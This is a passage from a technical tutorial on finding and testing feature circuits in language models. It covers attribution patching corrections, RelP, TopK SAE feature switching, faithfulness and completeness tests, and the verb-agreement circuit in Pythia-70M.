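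The correction reduced the median error across all heads and prompts from between 4 and 7 per cent to about 1 per cent. Most heads had small errors to begin with, so the correction matters more for the few heads with large errors near the edge of a circuit. One head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect-object task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. A single second-order step moved it up to 12th.

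#### The dispute over local fixes

Zhang and Wang argue that AtP\* and similar fixes are incomplete because they deal only with nonlinearity close to the patched node. To test this, they compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function with the curvature of the metric. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, much larger than the errors without correction.

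This is good evidence against using a neuron's own curvature, but AtP\* doesn't use it. The softmax fix is local because everything after the softmax remains linear, while GradDrop works on routes through the whole network. In a direct comparison on Pythia-410M, the average error for attention heads was 4.4 per cent with attribution patching, 2.9 with AtP\* and 1.0 with a single second-order step. However, Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of AtP\* and describe it differently from the original. In their description, the softmax fix makes the softmax linear instead of recomputing it, and GradDrop suppresses gradients from components whose activation changes region instead of dropping one layer at a time. They also list AtP\* as needing the same compute as attribution patching, although the original GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence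 about AtP\* as Kramár and colleagues designed it.

#### One product for many nodes

Correcting the estimate with a Hessian-vector product saves compute only if one product covers many nodes, because a single forward pass is enough to patch one node exactly. Zhang and Wang describe doing this by changing all the components together and reading off each component's part of the result.

That part also includes the node's interactions with all the other nodes. In the earlier example of a metric that multiplies two features, attribution patching correctly gives −1 for removing either one. The metric has no curvature in either feature alone, so neither estimate needs correcting. But the shared Hessian-vector product adds 0.5 to each, giving −0.5, the same error as with integrated gradients.

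In their circuit benchmark, Zhang and Wang avoided the problem by scoring each edge in isolation. With five steps, these scores gave better circuits than EAP and EAP-IG in five of six settings, but the result doesn't show how well the faster shared version would perform.

#### A score for reliability

The same calculation gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define the reliability score of an estimate as the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order one:

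$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\left|\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H\, \delta\right|}{\left|\delta^\top \nabla_a m\right|}$$

Despite its name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. When the score is near 1, the curvature could cancel or double the estimate. In the confident model the score is about 2.5, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable, even though one second-order step gives a result far from the right answer.

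In a sample of heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, a score cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of the components. The flagged group included 89 per cent of the components with an error above 50 per cent, but only 36 per cent of the group had an error that large. The score was much more accurate when the researchers excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, which matter least to a circuit.

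Zhang and Wang propose to screen all nodes by attribution patching, flag those with high scores, and apply the second-order correction only to these. They report that in GPT-2 small this gave 97 per cent of the benefit with 28 per cent of the computation. But the numerator of the score is the correction itself, so computing the score for every node already requires computing every correction. It makes more sense to correct every node and use the score to choose which ones to patch exactly.

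#### Where second-order correction does nothing

The theory assumes that the metric's second derivative changes smoothly. This holds for the GELU and SiLU functions in most language models, but not for a ReLU, which is straight on both sides of zero with a kink at zero. In the earlier example with $d = \text{ReLU}(1.5u - 1)$, the second derivative at the clean value is zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at −1.5, when the true effect is −1. The reliability score is also zero, so the estimate wrongly appears perfect. Using five steps gives −1.2 and using ten gives −1.05, but the estimate improves only because each step computes a new gradient.

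SAE encoders have kinks or jumps, and Zhang and Wang leave the curvature these add to future work. An appendix tests the correction on the features of two residual-stream SAEs in GPT-2 small. The correction reduced the average error by 81 per cent for one SAE and 86 per cent for the other, but the uncorrected estimates already had a correlation above 0.999 with the exact effects. The test covers node scores but not edges, because no later encoder lies between these features and the output.

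### Changing the backward rules

Like attribution patching, relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass, but it uses different rules to propagate backwards through each nonlinear part of the network. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes these rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for attributing a network's output to its inputs. Li and Subramani describe RelP as taking the gradient through a replacement model with the same forward pass as the original.

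| Part of the model | Ordinary gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Includes changes in the scaling factor | Holds the scaling factor constant |
| GELU or SiLU | Slope at the current input | Output divided by input |
| Attention | Includes changes in the attention weights | Holds the attention weights constant |
| Product of two branches in a gated MLP | Full gradient to each branch | Half the gradient to each branch |

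RelP can help with activation functions such as GELU. At an input of −1, a GELU has an output of −0.159 and a slope of −0.083. Setting the input to zero raises the output by 0.159, but the slope predicts a fall of 0.083. RelP instead divides the output by the input to get 0.159, then multiplies by the input's change of 1, which gives the exact answer. For a single activation function, this rule is always exact when the replacement value is zero.

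RelP's rule for gated MLPs, which halves the gradient, is a compromise. If one feature drives both branches, so that their product is $u^2$, lowering $u$ from 2 to 0 changes the product by −4. The ordinary gradient predicts −8, so halving it gives the right answer. But if the feature drives only one branch and the other stays at 2, the ordinary gradient correctly predicts −4 and RelP predicts −2.

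Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. RelP's estimates correlated better with the exact effects overall, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The gap was largest for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

For SAE features, RelP's advantage over integrated gradients is mainly speed. In Pythia-70M, Jafari and colleagues found that RelP's agreement circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared the two methods in Llama 3.1 8B, using one backward pass for RelP and ten for integrated gradients. RelP gave slightly better circuits with SAEs on MLP outputs, but not with residual-stream SAEs.

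AtP\* calculates how a patch changes the attention weights, while RelP holds them fixed. RelP therefore gives a score of zero to any feature that affects the output only by changing where a head attends. Attribution graphs with frozen attention miss the same features. This makes RelP a poor choice for behaviours such as answering multiple-choice questions. RelP also leaves the estimate in the ReLU example at −1.5, because an active ReLU's output divided by its input is 1, the same as its slope.

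### Features that switch on or off

An edge score predicts how a later feature's coefficient will change, assuming that the later SAE keeps the same features active. With a TopK SAE this assumption usually fails. Suppose $K = 2$ and removing an upstream feature slightly changes the pre-activations of three downstream features:

| Downstream feature | Pre-activation before | Pre-activation after | Coefficient before | True coefficient after | Predicted coefficient after |
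|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| C | 1.9 | 1.95 | 0 | 1.95 | 0 |

The gradients predict all three pre-activations perfectly, but B and C change places, so two of the three predicted coefficients are badly wrong.

Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Setting one active feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the total squared change in the coefficients. Lowering the feature's coefficient by a tenth changed which features were active in only 19 to 25 per cent of cases.

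The remedy is to choose the active features again. The method adds the predicted change to the pre-activation of every downstream feature, including inactive ones, and then applies the TopK rule. This gives the correct value for all three coefficients in the table, and it is exact whenever the layer in between responds linearly to the change. Li calls the corrected graph a margin graph, where a feature's margin is the distance its pre-activation must move to switch the feature on or off.

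On a pair of SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the median error in the predicted change fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. The improvement came from comparing the new pre-activations with each other. A version that compared them with the old cut-off did far worse.

ReLU SAEs hardly have this problem. On a ReLU pair from the same layers of a closely related model, the error was 0.075 with the ordinary method and 0.022 after selecting again. At least one feature crossed zero in 69 per cent of cases, but because ReLU coefficients don't jump, these features accounted for only 5 per cent of the squared change. Marks and colleagues used ReLU SAEs, so their edges are much less prone to this error. Li did not test JumpReLU SAEs such as those in Gemma Scope, whose coefficients do jump but whose features don't displace one another.

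Selecting again works less well when many features change together. When all 16 active features of the upstream SAE were set to zero on the Pythia-70M pair, the margin graph had an error of 0.670, slightly worse than the ordinary method's 0.631. Integrated gradients followed by a new selection kept the error at or below 0.124 for every group size.

#### Better coefficients, worse predictions of the output

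Li also wrote the predicted coefficients back into Pythia-70M and measured how well they predicted an intervention's effect on verb agreement. The average error was 0.146 logits for the ordinary graph's coefficients and 0.285 for the margin graph's, which is worse than the 0.237 from predicting no effect.

The SAE's error explains this. When feature C replaces feature B, the SAE's reconstruction suddenly loses one direction and gains another, but the model's activation barely changes. Normally the error node also changes and cancels most of the jump, but the experiment kept the error at its old value, so nothing cancelled it. Across the five TopK pairs, the part of the reconstruction from features that switched was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the model's activation.

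Much of the switching therefore changes how the SAE represents the activation but has little effect on what the model does next. Selecting again helps predict which features will be active after an intervention. For predicting the output, it is safer to let the whole activation change, including the SAE's error. The same applies to effects that cross several layers. When Li predicted coefficients two layers ahead by decoding the predicted features at the middle layer, the prediction errors were 0.884 and 0.999 for the two kinds of graph. Carrying the change in the full activation through both layers reduced the prediction error to 0.053.

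#### Comparing graphs from different SAEs

Two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random seeds learn somewhat different features. Li trained pairs of TopK SAEs from six seeds and tried to translate the graph of one into the features of another. Matching features one to one reproduced 22 per cent of the whole graph, measured by its squared entries. Writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other seed reproduced 57 per cent.

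The combinations reproduced 85 per cent of the part of the graph between active features when they could use all the other SAE's features, but only 47 per cent when they were limited to the features active there. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cut-off recovered 73 per cent of the loss, compared with 11 per cent for a random tenth. So if a node appears in one seed's graph and not in another's, the second SAE may well have a similar feature that narrowly missed being active.

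#### When to recompute instead

Running the next layer again gives the exact coefficients, and on an Nvidia A100 GPU it was also faster than using the margin graph. For 48 interventions at one position, rerunning the layer took 2.93 milliseconds and the margin graph took 10.3. The margin graph stayed slower on the A100 even at 768 interventions, but on an Apple M4 it had become faster by 192 interventions. The margin graph is therefore mainly useful for understanding why a set of active features changes.

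### Verifying the scores

Exact patching is the only correction that works for every cause of error, but patching every node is often impractical. For a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, it would mean patching 2.7 billion neuron nodes. Kramár and colleagues therefore use attribution patching as a filter. They patch nodes exactly in order of estimated effect, starting with the largest, a step they call verification. This removes overestimated nodes, and the computation it takes depends on how many nodes they verify.

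Verification alone can't find a node whose estimate is close to zero, so the list also needs nodes that are likely to have been underestimated. A workable procedure for feature circuits is:

1. Score all the features and errors with attribution patching, or with integrated gradients if the model is small enough. Take absolute values before averaging over prompts, and keep the signed scores as well.
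2. Flag the doubtful nodes. These include nodes with a high reliability score, nodes whose rank changes a lot under GradDrop or RelP, and features in the early layers, where Marks and colleagues found the worst underestimates.
3. Patch the nodes exactly in order of estimated effect, and continue until the measured effects have stayed below the circuit's threshold for many nodes in a row. Then patch the flagged nodes further down the list.
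4. Replace the estimates with the measured effects and apply the threshold again.
5. Patch random groups of the remaining nodes. If the groups that contain a certain node have clearly different effects from those that don't, the screening missed it.
6. For the important edges, change the upstream feature, run the model as far as the downstream SAE and read off the new coefficient. To measure only the direct connection, hold the nodes in between at their clean values.

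Kramár and colleagues use random groups of nodes to put a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect. Two nodes' effects can cancel within a group, but the same two nodes are unlikely to be together in every group.

The exact measurements can also improve the estimates for unpatched nodes. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* patches a sample of nodes with large, medium and small estimates, takes the median error and adds it to every unmeasured estimate. This works because many errors on the same prompt have the same sign. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with spending the same time verifying more of the largest estimates.

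A shared correction may not change the circuit much, because adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate leaves their order unchanged, except for nodes near zero when the ranking ignores signs. It would also be wrong for SAE features that are inactive on both prompts, because their effect is exactly zero.

Correcting each component separately is more promising for circuits averaged over many prompts, because a component's error tends to recur from one prompt to the next. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* also estimated the average error of each attention head from an initial set of prompts. On factual completion, correcting for this error reduced the error in the heads' average effects on new prompts by 75 to 79 per cent without any further exact patching. The initial measurements save computation overall only after a few thousand prompts, and most feature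 circuits use far fewer.

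## Pruning the graph and testing the circuit

Pruning keeps only the nodes and edges with large scores. Researchers then test this proposed circuit by switching off the rest of the model.

### Choosing the thresholds

The node threshold $T_N$ and edge threshold $T_E$ that Marks and colleagues used varied with the behaviour:

| Behaviour in Pythia-70M | $T_N$ | $T_E$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across a relative clause or a prepositional phrase | 0.1 | 0.01 |
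| Simple agreement, and agreement within a relative clause | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Classifying biographies by profession | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Continuing a numbered sequence | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Predicting "to" after words such as "remember" | 0.25 | 0.001 |

The edge threshold is usually a tenth of the node threshold, but in the last row it is 1/250 of the node threshold, so the graph in that row keeps much weaker connections. The sizes of circuits found at different thresholds are not directly comparable.

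A low threshold gives a circuit that reproduces more of the behaviour but has too many nodes to label by hand. Marks and colleagues chose 0.1 for the relative-clause circuit to keep the labelling manageable.

Another selection rule, used by Li and Subramani, keeps a fixed percentage of the nodes, but this gives the same number whether the behaviour depends on five nodes or five thousand. In one case study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* keeps a neuron if its score is at least 0.5 per cent of the sum of the five largest logits, so the cut-off adjusts to the prompt. None of these rules determines the right circuit size, so plotting test scores for circuits of many sizes is more informative than testing a circuit at one threshold.

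### Faithfulness

To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues replace every node outside it with that node's average value over the dataset, an operation called mean ablation. Then they compute

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's average metric, $m(C)$ is the average metric with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average metric with every node ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's average, and a score of 0 means it does no better than ablating everything.

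Suppose a feature for plural nouns has a coefficient of 3 when the subject is plural and 0 when it is singular, and half of the prompts have plural subjects. Mean ablation sets it to 1.5 on every prompt, so it no longer carries any information about the subject. A feature with a coefficient of 2 on every prompt has a mean of 2, so ablating it changes nothing. The test therefore misses features that only indicate that a verb is due, as does a comparison of paired prompts. Setting nodes to zero would be a stricter test here, but it can put the model in a state that no real input produces.

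For prompts that follow a template, Marks and colleagues calculate a separate mean for each token position, as they do with scores.

### Completeness

A circuit can do the task alone even though other parts of the model can also do it. To check for this, Marks and colleagues ablate only the circuit and measure the faithfulness of its complement, $M \setminus C$, which should ideally be 0.

Here is an invented case, where the metric is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the incorrect one:

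| What stays intact | Average metric | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3.0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only the circuit | 2.5 | $(2.5 - 0.5)/(3.0 - 0.5) = 0.8$ |
| Everything except the circuit | 1.5 | $(1.5 - 0.5)/(3.0 - 0.5) = 0.4$ |

The circuit alone reproduces 80 per cent of the behaviour, and the rest of the model alone reproduces 40 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent because each can produce some of the same behaviour without the other.

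Conversely, an incomplete circuit can get a perfect completeness score when a behaviour needs several nodes at once. If ten nodes form a chain and all of them are necessary, ablating any one of them stops the behaviour. A "circuit" containing only that node gets a perfect completeness score of 0, but its faithfulness is also 0. A low score for the complement shows that the circuit contains something necessary, but other necessary parts may still be missing, so the two scores have to be read together.

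Faithfulness can also rise above 1 if ablation removes nodes that lowered the model's score for the right answer. Because faithfulness is computed from averages, it can hide failures on single prompts. For example, if the model scores 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 5 on one and 1 on the other, the circuit's faithfulness is still 1.

### The test on verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested circuits in Pythia-70M for four kinds of sentence:

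| Kind | Example prompt | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" | are |
| Within a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" | like |
| Across a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" | have |

They found the circuits on one set of prompt pairs, varied the node threshold, and measured faithfulness on held-out data. They also built circuits from neurons by the same method. Averaged over the four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the behaviour, whereas the neuron circuits required ablating hundreds of neurons.

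The labeled circuit does much worse than this average. It has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it fails to recover nearly four fifths of the model's performance on agreement across a relative clause. For the average over four kinds of sentence to exceed 0.5 at a similar size, the other three would have to average about 0.6. So even within one paper, the graph people read may not be the one that does well on the test.

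#### Leaving out the early layers

These scores cover the model only from layer 2 onwards. Marks and colleagues found that nodes in the early layers typically handle specific tokens. The words in the test prompts don't always match those used to find the circuit. A circuit found on prompts about teachers might include an early feature for "teachers" but none for "pilots". Ablating the "pilots" feature would then make the circuit fail on prompts about pilots, even if its later nodes handled all plural subjects the same way.

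Leaving out the early layers is reasonable for testing whether the later steps are general, but it makes the test easier. Pythia-70M has only six layers, so this exempts a third of them. The scores provide little evidence about whether a small circuit can recognise a singular or plural subject.

#### Error nodes in the comparison

Counting nodes favours the feature circuits because of their error nodes. An error node in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers, but it counts as one node, like a feature or a neuron. A circuit of 80 features and 20 errors would have 100 nodes but keep $80 + 20 \times 512 = 10{,}320$ numbers intact.

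Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, so they also tested the circuits with error nodes removed. Removing the attention and MLP errors did limited damage. Also removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness any circuit could reach. This is unsurprising, because without these errors the model passes only an imperfect reconstruction from each layer to the next.

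The features in these circuits therefore can't do the whole task without the errors. But ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the behaviour even when all the errors stayed in place, which is good evidence that the errors don't contain a second copy of the mechanism.

### Are neurons just as sparse?

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reopened the choice between features and neurons, which the figure of 1,500 neurons had seemed to settle. It used a different kind of neuron, a different attribution method and different models.

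Marks and colleagues use "neuron" to mean any single entry of the vectors to which they attached SAEs, such as the output of an MLP layer. The later paper used neurons in the usual sense, meaning the outputs of the nonlinear function inside the MLP.

The choice between inner neurons and output entries matters because an MLP's second matrix spreads each active inner neuron's effect over the whole output vector. A single neuron that is active on plural subjects could appear as a small change in each of the 512 entries of Pythia-70M's MLP output. A circuit made of output entries would need many of them to capture what that one neuron does. The nonlinear function also acts separately on each inner neuron, but not on each output entry, which favors using single neurons for single purposes.

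The researchers ran the same four agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for that model, with 300 prompt pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it. With integrated gradients, circuits of inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output entries, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. With RelP instead, about 200 inner neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the SAEs on the MLP outputs.

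The main pattern held in several checks. Inner neurons still gave much smaller circuits than output entries when the researchers scored nodes without paired prompts, and when they ablated nodes to zero instead of the mean. Inner neurons also performed similarly to SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits from SAEs with about 65,000 features were no sparser than circuits from SAEs with about 16,000.

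#### How far the results conflict

Both papers found that single entries of a layer's output make poor nodes, so the later paper supports the measurement in Pythia-70M, but it contradicts the broader conclusion that features give much smaller circuits than neurons of any kind. Neither paper tested the inner neurons of Pythia-70M, so features may have a larger advantage in that model.

The figures of 200 neurons and 100 features aren't directly comparable either. The circuits of Marks and colleagues include attention, MLP and residual-stream nodes, and the test ablates everything outside the circuit at all of these sites. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes circuits with nodes of only one type and a test that ablates only the other nodes of that type. When those nodes are MLP neurons, attention runs normally and can carry information about the subject to the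 verb without adding to the node count. A faithfulness of 1 then means that the 200 neurons supply everything the MLP neurons contribute to the task, which is only part of what the model does.

The fairest evidence is the later paper's comparison of inner neurons with SAEs on MLP outputs in the same model. On these tasks, circuits of SAE features were not clearly smaller than circuits of neurons. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, so their circuits need no error nodes.

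Small circuits still have to be readable. Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable each node was from 0 to 100:

| Nodes | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Top 30 for agreement across a relative clause | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Top 30 for classifying biographies | 81.5 | 36.0 |

The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other readers might give different scores. The neurons came from the layers' outputs, so the ratings don't show whether inner neurons are interpretable.

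The neurons in the later paper's examples vary in how easy they are to interpret. The paper used automatically written descriptions of Llama's neurons. For subject-verb agreement across a prepositional phrase, the highest-scoring neuron at the subject has one description for positive values, about the token "podem", and another for negative values, about direct references to objects or concepts. Neither description mentions grammatical number, but when the researchers read the texts that activate the neuron most, they found that it takes negative values on English plural subjects. Another neuron is active on plural nouns in several languages, which is as clear as a good SAE feature. The researchers concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

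A new feature circuit needs to be compared with a baseline circuit of inner neurons found with the same attribution method. If the neurons do as well on the test, SAEs are worth training only if their features are easier to understand than the neurons.

### Testing the edges

Switching off nodes doesn't test the edges between those that remain. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also tried to test edges. The researchers kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gives about 500,000 possible edges, and ranked the edges by three methods. They pruned the weakest edges and removed any neuron that had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. The best method was a version of RelP that blocks the gradient through the MLP layers between the two neurons, so that each score covers only the direct effect. Its circuits reached a faithfulness of over 80 per cent with about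 100,000 edges. The researchers describe this as 10 per cent of the possible edges, but it is about 20 per cent.

This evaluation is a weak test of any particular edge because it still ablates neurons. An edge affects the result only if removing it helps disconnect a neuron. It is also hard to see what a reader could learn from 100,000 edges. Exact patching is a better test of a single important connection.

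### Scoring every size at once

*MIB*, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, avoids choosing a threshold by testing circuits of many sizes. Let $C_k$ be the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the model's edges. The benchmark has two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 \text{faithfulness}(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - \text{faithfulness}(C_k)\right| dk$$

A higher CPR means that the circuits perform the task better, and a lower CMD means that they behave more like the full model. Suppose faithfulness is 1.4 for half of the circuit sizes and 0.6 for the other half. CPR is then 1, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size, but CMD is 0.4 instead of 0. CMD is the more relevant score for explaining what a model does.

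An appendix to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* adds RelP to the benchmark's results for Llama 3.1. These are average CMD scores over five tasks:

| Method | Average CMD |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.45 |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 0.41 |
| EAP | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.16 |
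| RelP, adapted to the benchmark | 0.08 |

Scoring edges worked far better than scoring nodes. One likely reason is that removing a node cuts off all of its output, while removing an edge cuts off only the node's output to one other node. Among the edge methods, averaging the gradient gave no improvement on this model. Averaging mattered most on the two sets of school science questions, where blending activations scored 0.30 and 0.37, compared with 0.11 and 0.18 for plain EAP.

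RelP only ties with EAP in this table, although the paper says that the benchmark confirms RelP as the best attribution method. The printed task scores average 0.084 for RelP and 0.080 for EAP. The nodes in this track are also much larger than features, so the ranking may differ for feature circuits.

### Does the circuit recur across examples?

Faithfulness and completeness are averages over a dataset, so neither can show whether a circuit combines many mechanisms that are each used on a few prompts. Li and Subramani test for this using their separate circuits for each example. The consensus circuit consists of the nodes that appear in at least a share $P$ of those circuits, and reuse is the average fraction of an example's circuit that is in the consensus circuit.

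If three examples have the circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, e, f}, and $P$ is 50 per cent, the consensus is {a, b}. It covers two thirds of each of the first two circuits and one third of the third, so reuse is 56 per cent.

The researchers ran this test on five models and six tasks, including sums, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task and science questions. Reuse was high for heads and MLP layers, but the median for neurons was only 3.9 per cent when $P$ was 50 per cent. Neuron reuse fell below 2 per cent when a neuron had to appear in three quarters of the examples, and was practically zero at 85 per cent.

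The shared neurons can be important even when reuse is low. In the model with the fewest neurons, 229,376, the top 10 per cent is about 23,000 neurons per example. A reuse of 3.9 per cent means that about 900 of them belong to the consensus, which must therefore contain between 900 and 1,800 neurons, less than 1 per cent of the total. Yet ablating the consensus neurons lowered accuracy by about 51 points more than ablating the same number of random neurons. Reuse may be low partly because many of the other neurons in each list have tiny scores that put them just inside the cut-off on one example and just outside it on the next. This can't be the full explanation, because reuse stayed far lower for neurons than for components at every circuit size tested, down to 1 per cent.

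Some of the variation could also be a real part of the mechanism. A model that adds numbers may use one feature for numbers ending in 6 and another for numbers ending in 9, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Neither feature appears in most examples, but both belong in an explanation of addition. Here it helps to group related features before checking whether the same step recurs.

### Does it belong to one task?

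Ablating almost any large part of a model lowers its accuracy, so Li and Subramani use two comparisons. To test necessity, they compare ablating the circuit with ablating a random set of nodes outside it, matched in number and type. To test specificity, they take the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit and subtract the average drop from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. If accuracy drops 50 points with the task's own circuit ablated and an average of 20 with the others, the specificity gap is 30 points.

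| Nodes | Gap with EAP-IG | Gap with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers pass the necessity test on most tasks but aren't specific, because they share too many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP layers. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the first token.

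Removing the components that a task's circuit shares with other circuits doesn't usually leave a task-specific circuit. For most tasks, ablating the remaining components damaged the other tasks at least as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, where ablating them removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

Neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlap, apart from those for two sets of questions from the same science benchmark. The circuits were specific to their tasks except on the indirect-object task, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This is consistent with the circuit found by hand for this task in GPT-2 small, which consists entirely of attention heads. A circuit limited to MLP neurons can't represent such a mechanism, however carefully one scores the neurons.

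#### SAE features on the same tests

Li and Subramani used public SAEs in Gemma-2-2B to test whether features combine the consistency of large components with the specificity of neurons. Feature circuits were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits. They were about as specific, with an average gap of 28.3 per cent of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7 per cent for neuron circuits and no gap for component circuits. Features and neurons were also equally necessary on every task.

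This result, from different tasks, agrees with the finding that neurons and features give circuits of similar size. It is still preliminary because it covers one model, with SAEs only on the residual stream, and those SAEs reconstructed the task prompts poorly in the later layers. Better SAEs might give more consistent circuits. For now, a feature circuit averaged over a dataset may describe a task without describing what the model does on most of the dataset's examples.

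Overlap between circuits is reasonable when the tasks are similar. Marks and colleagues found that their circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share over 85 per cent of their features, and the model has to solve nearly the same problem in both. If circuits for agreement and addition overlapped as much, that would suggest that the shared features are needed for almost any text.

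### Changing the wording

A circuit can also depend on how researchers wrote the prompts. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which circuits found on a fixed template didn't always carry over to paraphrases, and different patch inputs for the same task led to different circuits.

Their alternative uses no patch inputs. They write several paraphrases of each example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and average it over the paraphrases, which tends to cancel the effects of wording and preserve those of the task. They then look for directions that the averaged gradients share across examples, and give high scores to components that contribute heavily to those directions. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, they report results comparable to or better than those of EAP and related methods.

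The method ranks attention heads and MLP weight matrices, so it doesn't apply directly to SAE features. But feature circuits raise the same concern, since a circuit found with the template "The athlete that the managers like" should still work on "The athlete whom the managers like". Rewording can move the subject to a different token position, so a fair comparison has to match nodes by their role in the sentence or sum each feature's scores over all positions.

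### What to ask of a published circuit

A reader who wants to rely on a feature circuit should look for the following:

1. **Faithfulness at several sizes, on held-out prompts.** The report should state which layers were exempt, what values replaced the ablated nodes, and where the circuit in the diagram falls on the curve.
2. **The complement's score, with a control.** Ablating a random set of the same size and type shows how much damage to expect from any ablation.
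3. **The number of error nodes.** Faithfulness without them shows how much the features explain by themselves.
4. **A baseline of MLP neurons.** The neurons and the features need the same attribution method, the same prompts and the same rule about which parts of the model stay intact.
5. **How often each node matters.** A feature that passes the threshold on 5 per cent of examples needs a different description from one that passes on all of them.
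6. **The effect on other tasks.** At least one should be closely related and one unrelated.
7. **Results on reworded prompts.** If the features have changed, it is worth checking whether the new ones play the same roles.
8. **An intervention for each important edge.** If the explanation says that one feature activates another, changing the first in the original model should change the second by about the predicted amount.

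How a circuit will be used determines which failures matter most. Someone who plans to remove a behaviour by deleting features needs good results on other tasks too, because otherwise the deletion will damage the model's performance on them. Someone explaining a single output can accept a circuit that never recurs on other inputs, as long as they don't claim it shows how the model performs the task in general.

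## Reading and using a circuit

Marks and colleagues labelled every node in one of their circuits to work out how Pythia-70M makes a verb agree with its subject. They used another circuit to change what a classifier relies on, which is a harder test of whether the labels are right.

### Two pathways to the verb

After "The girl that the teacher sees", the model should predict "has", and after "The girls that the teacher sees" it should predict "have". With a node threshold of 0.1, the circuit for this kind of sentence has 86 nodes, which the researchers sorted by role:

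| Role | Where it acts in the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Noun number detector | "girl" or "girls" | Registers whether the subject is singular or plural |
| Clause start detector | "that" | Registers that a relative clause has begun |
| Clause end detector | "sees" | Registers that the clause is over |
| Verb form discriminator | "sees", where the model predicts the next word | Promotes singular or plural verbs |

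The graph can be read as two pathways. In the first, features detect the subject's number and then promote matching verb forms in general, without using the sentence's structure. The second starts with the same detectors but also uses features that mark the clause's boundaries. Attention moves the subject's number to the last word of the clause, where it helps select the verb.

Many of the boundary detectors respond to prepositional phrases as well as relative clauses. This explains much of the overlap between the circuits for the two kinds of sentence.

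The final version of the paper repeats the study in Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope. That circuit has 223 nodes and the same two pathways. It also contains features that the researchers did not report in Pythia, which they call noun phrase number trackers. These stay active from the main noun to the end of its phrase. One is active throughout plural noun phrases but switches off on a singular phrase inside them. A tracker keeps the subject's number available at each position, so the model relies less on retrieving it from earlier positions.

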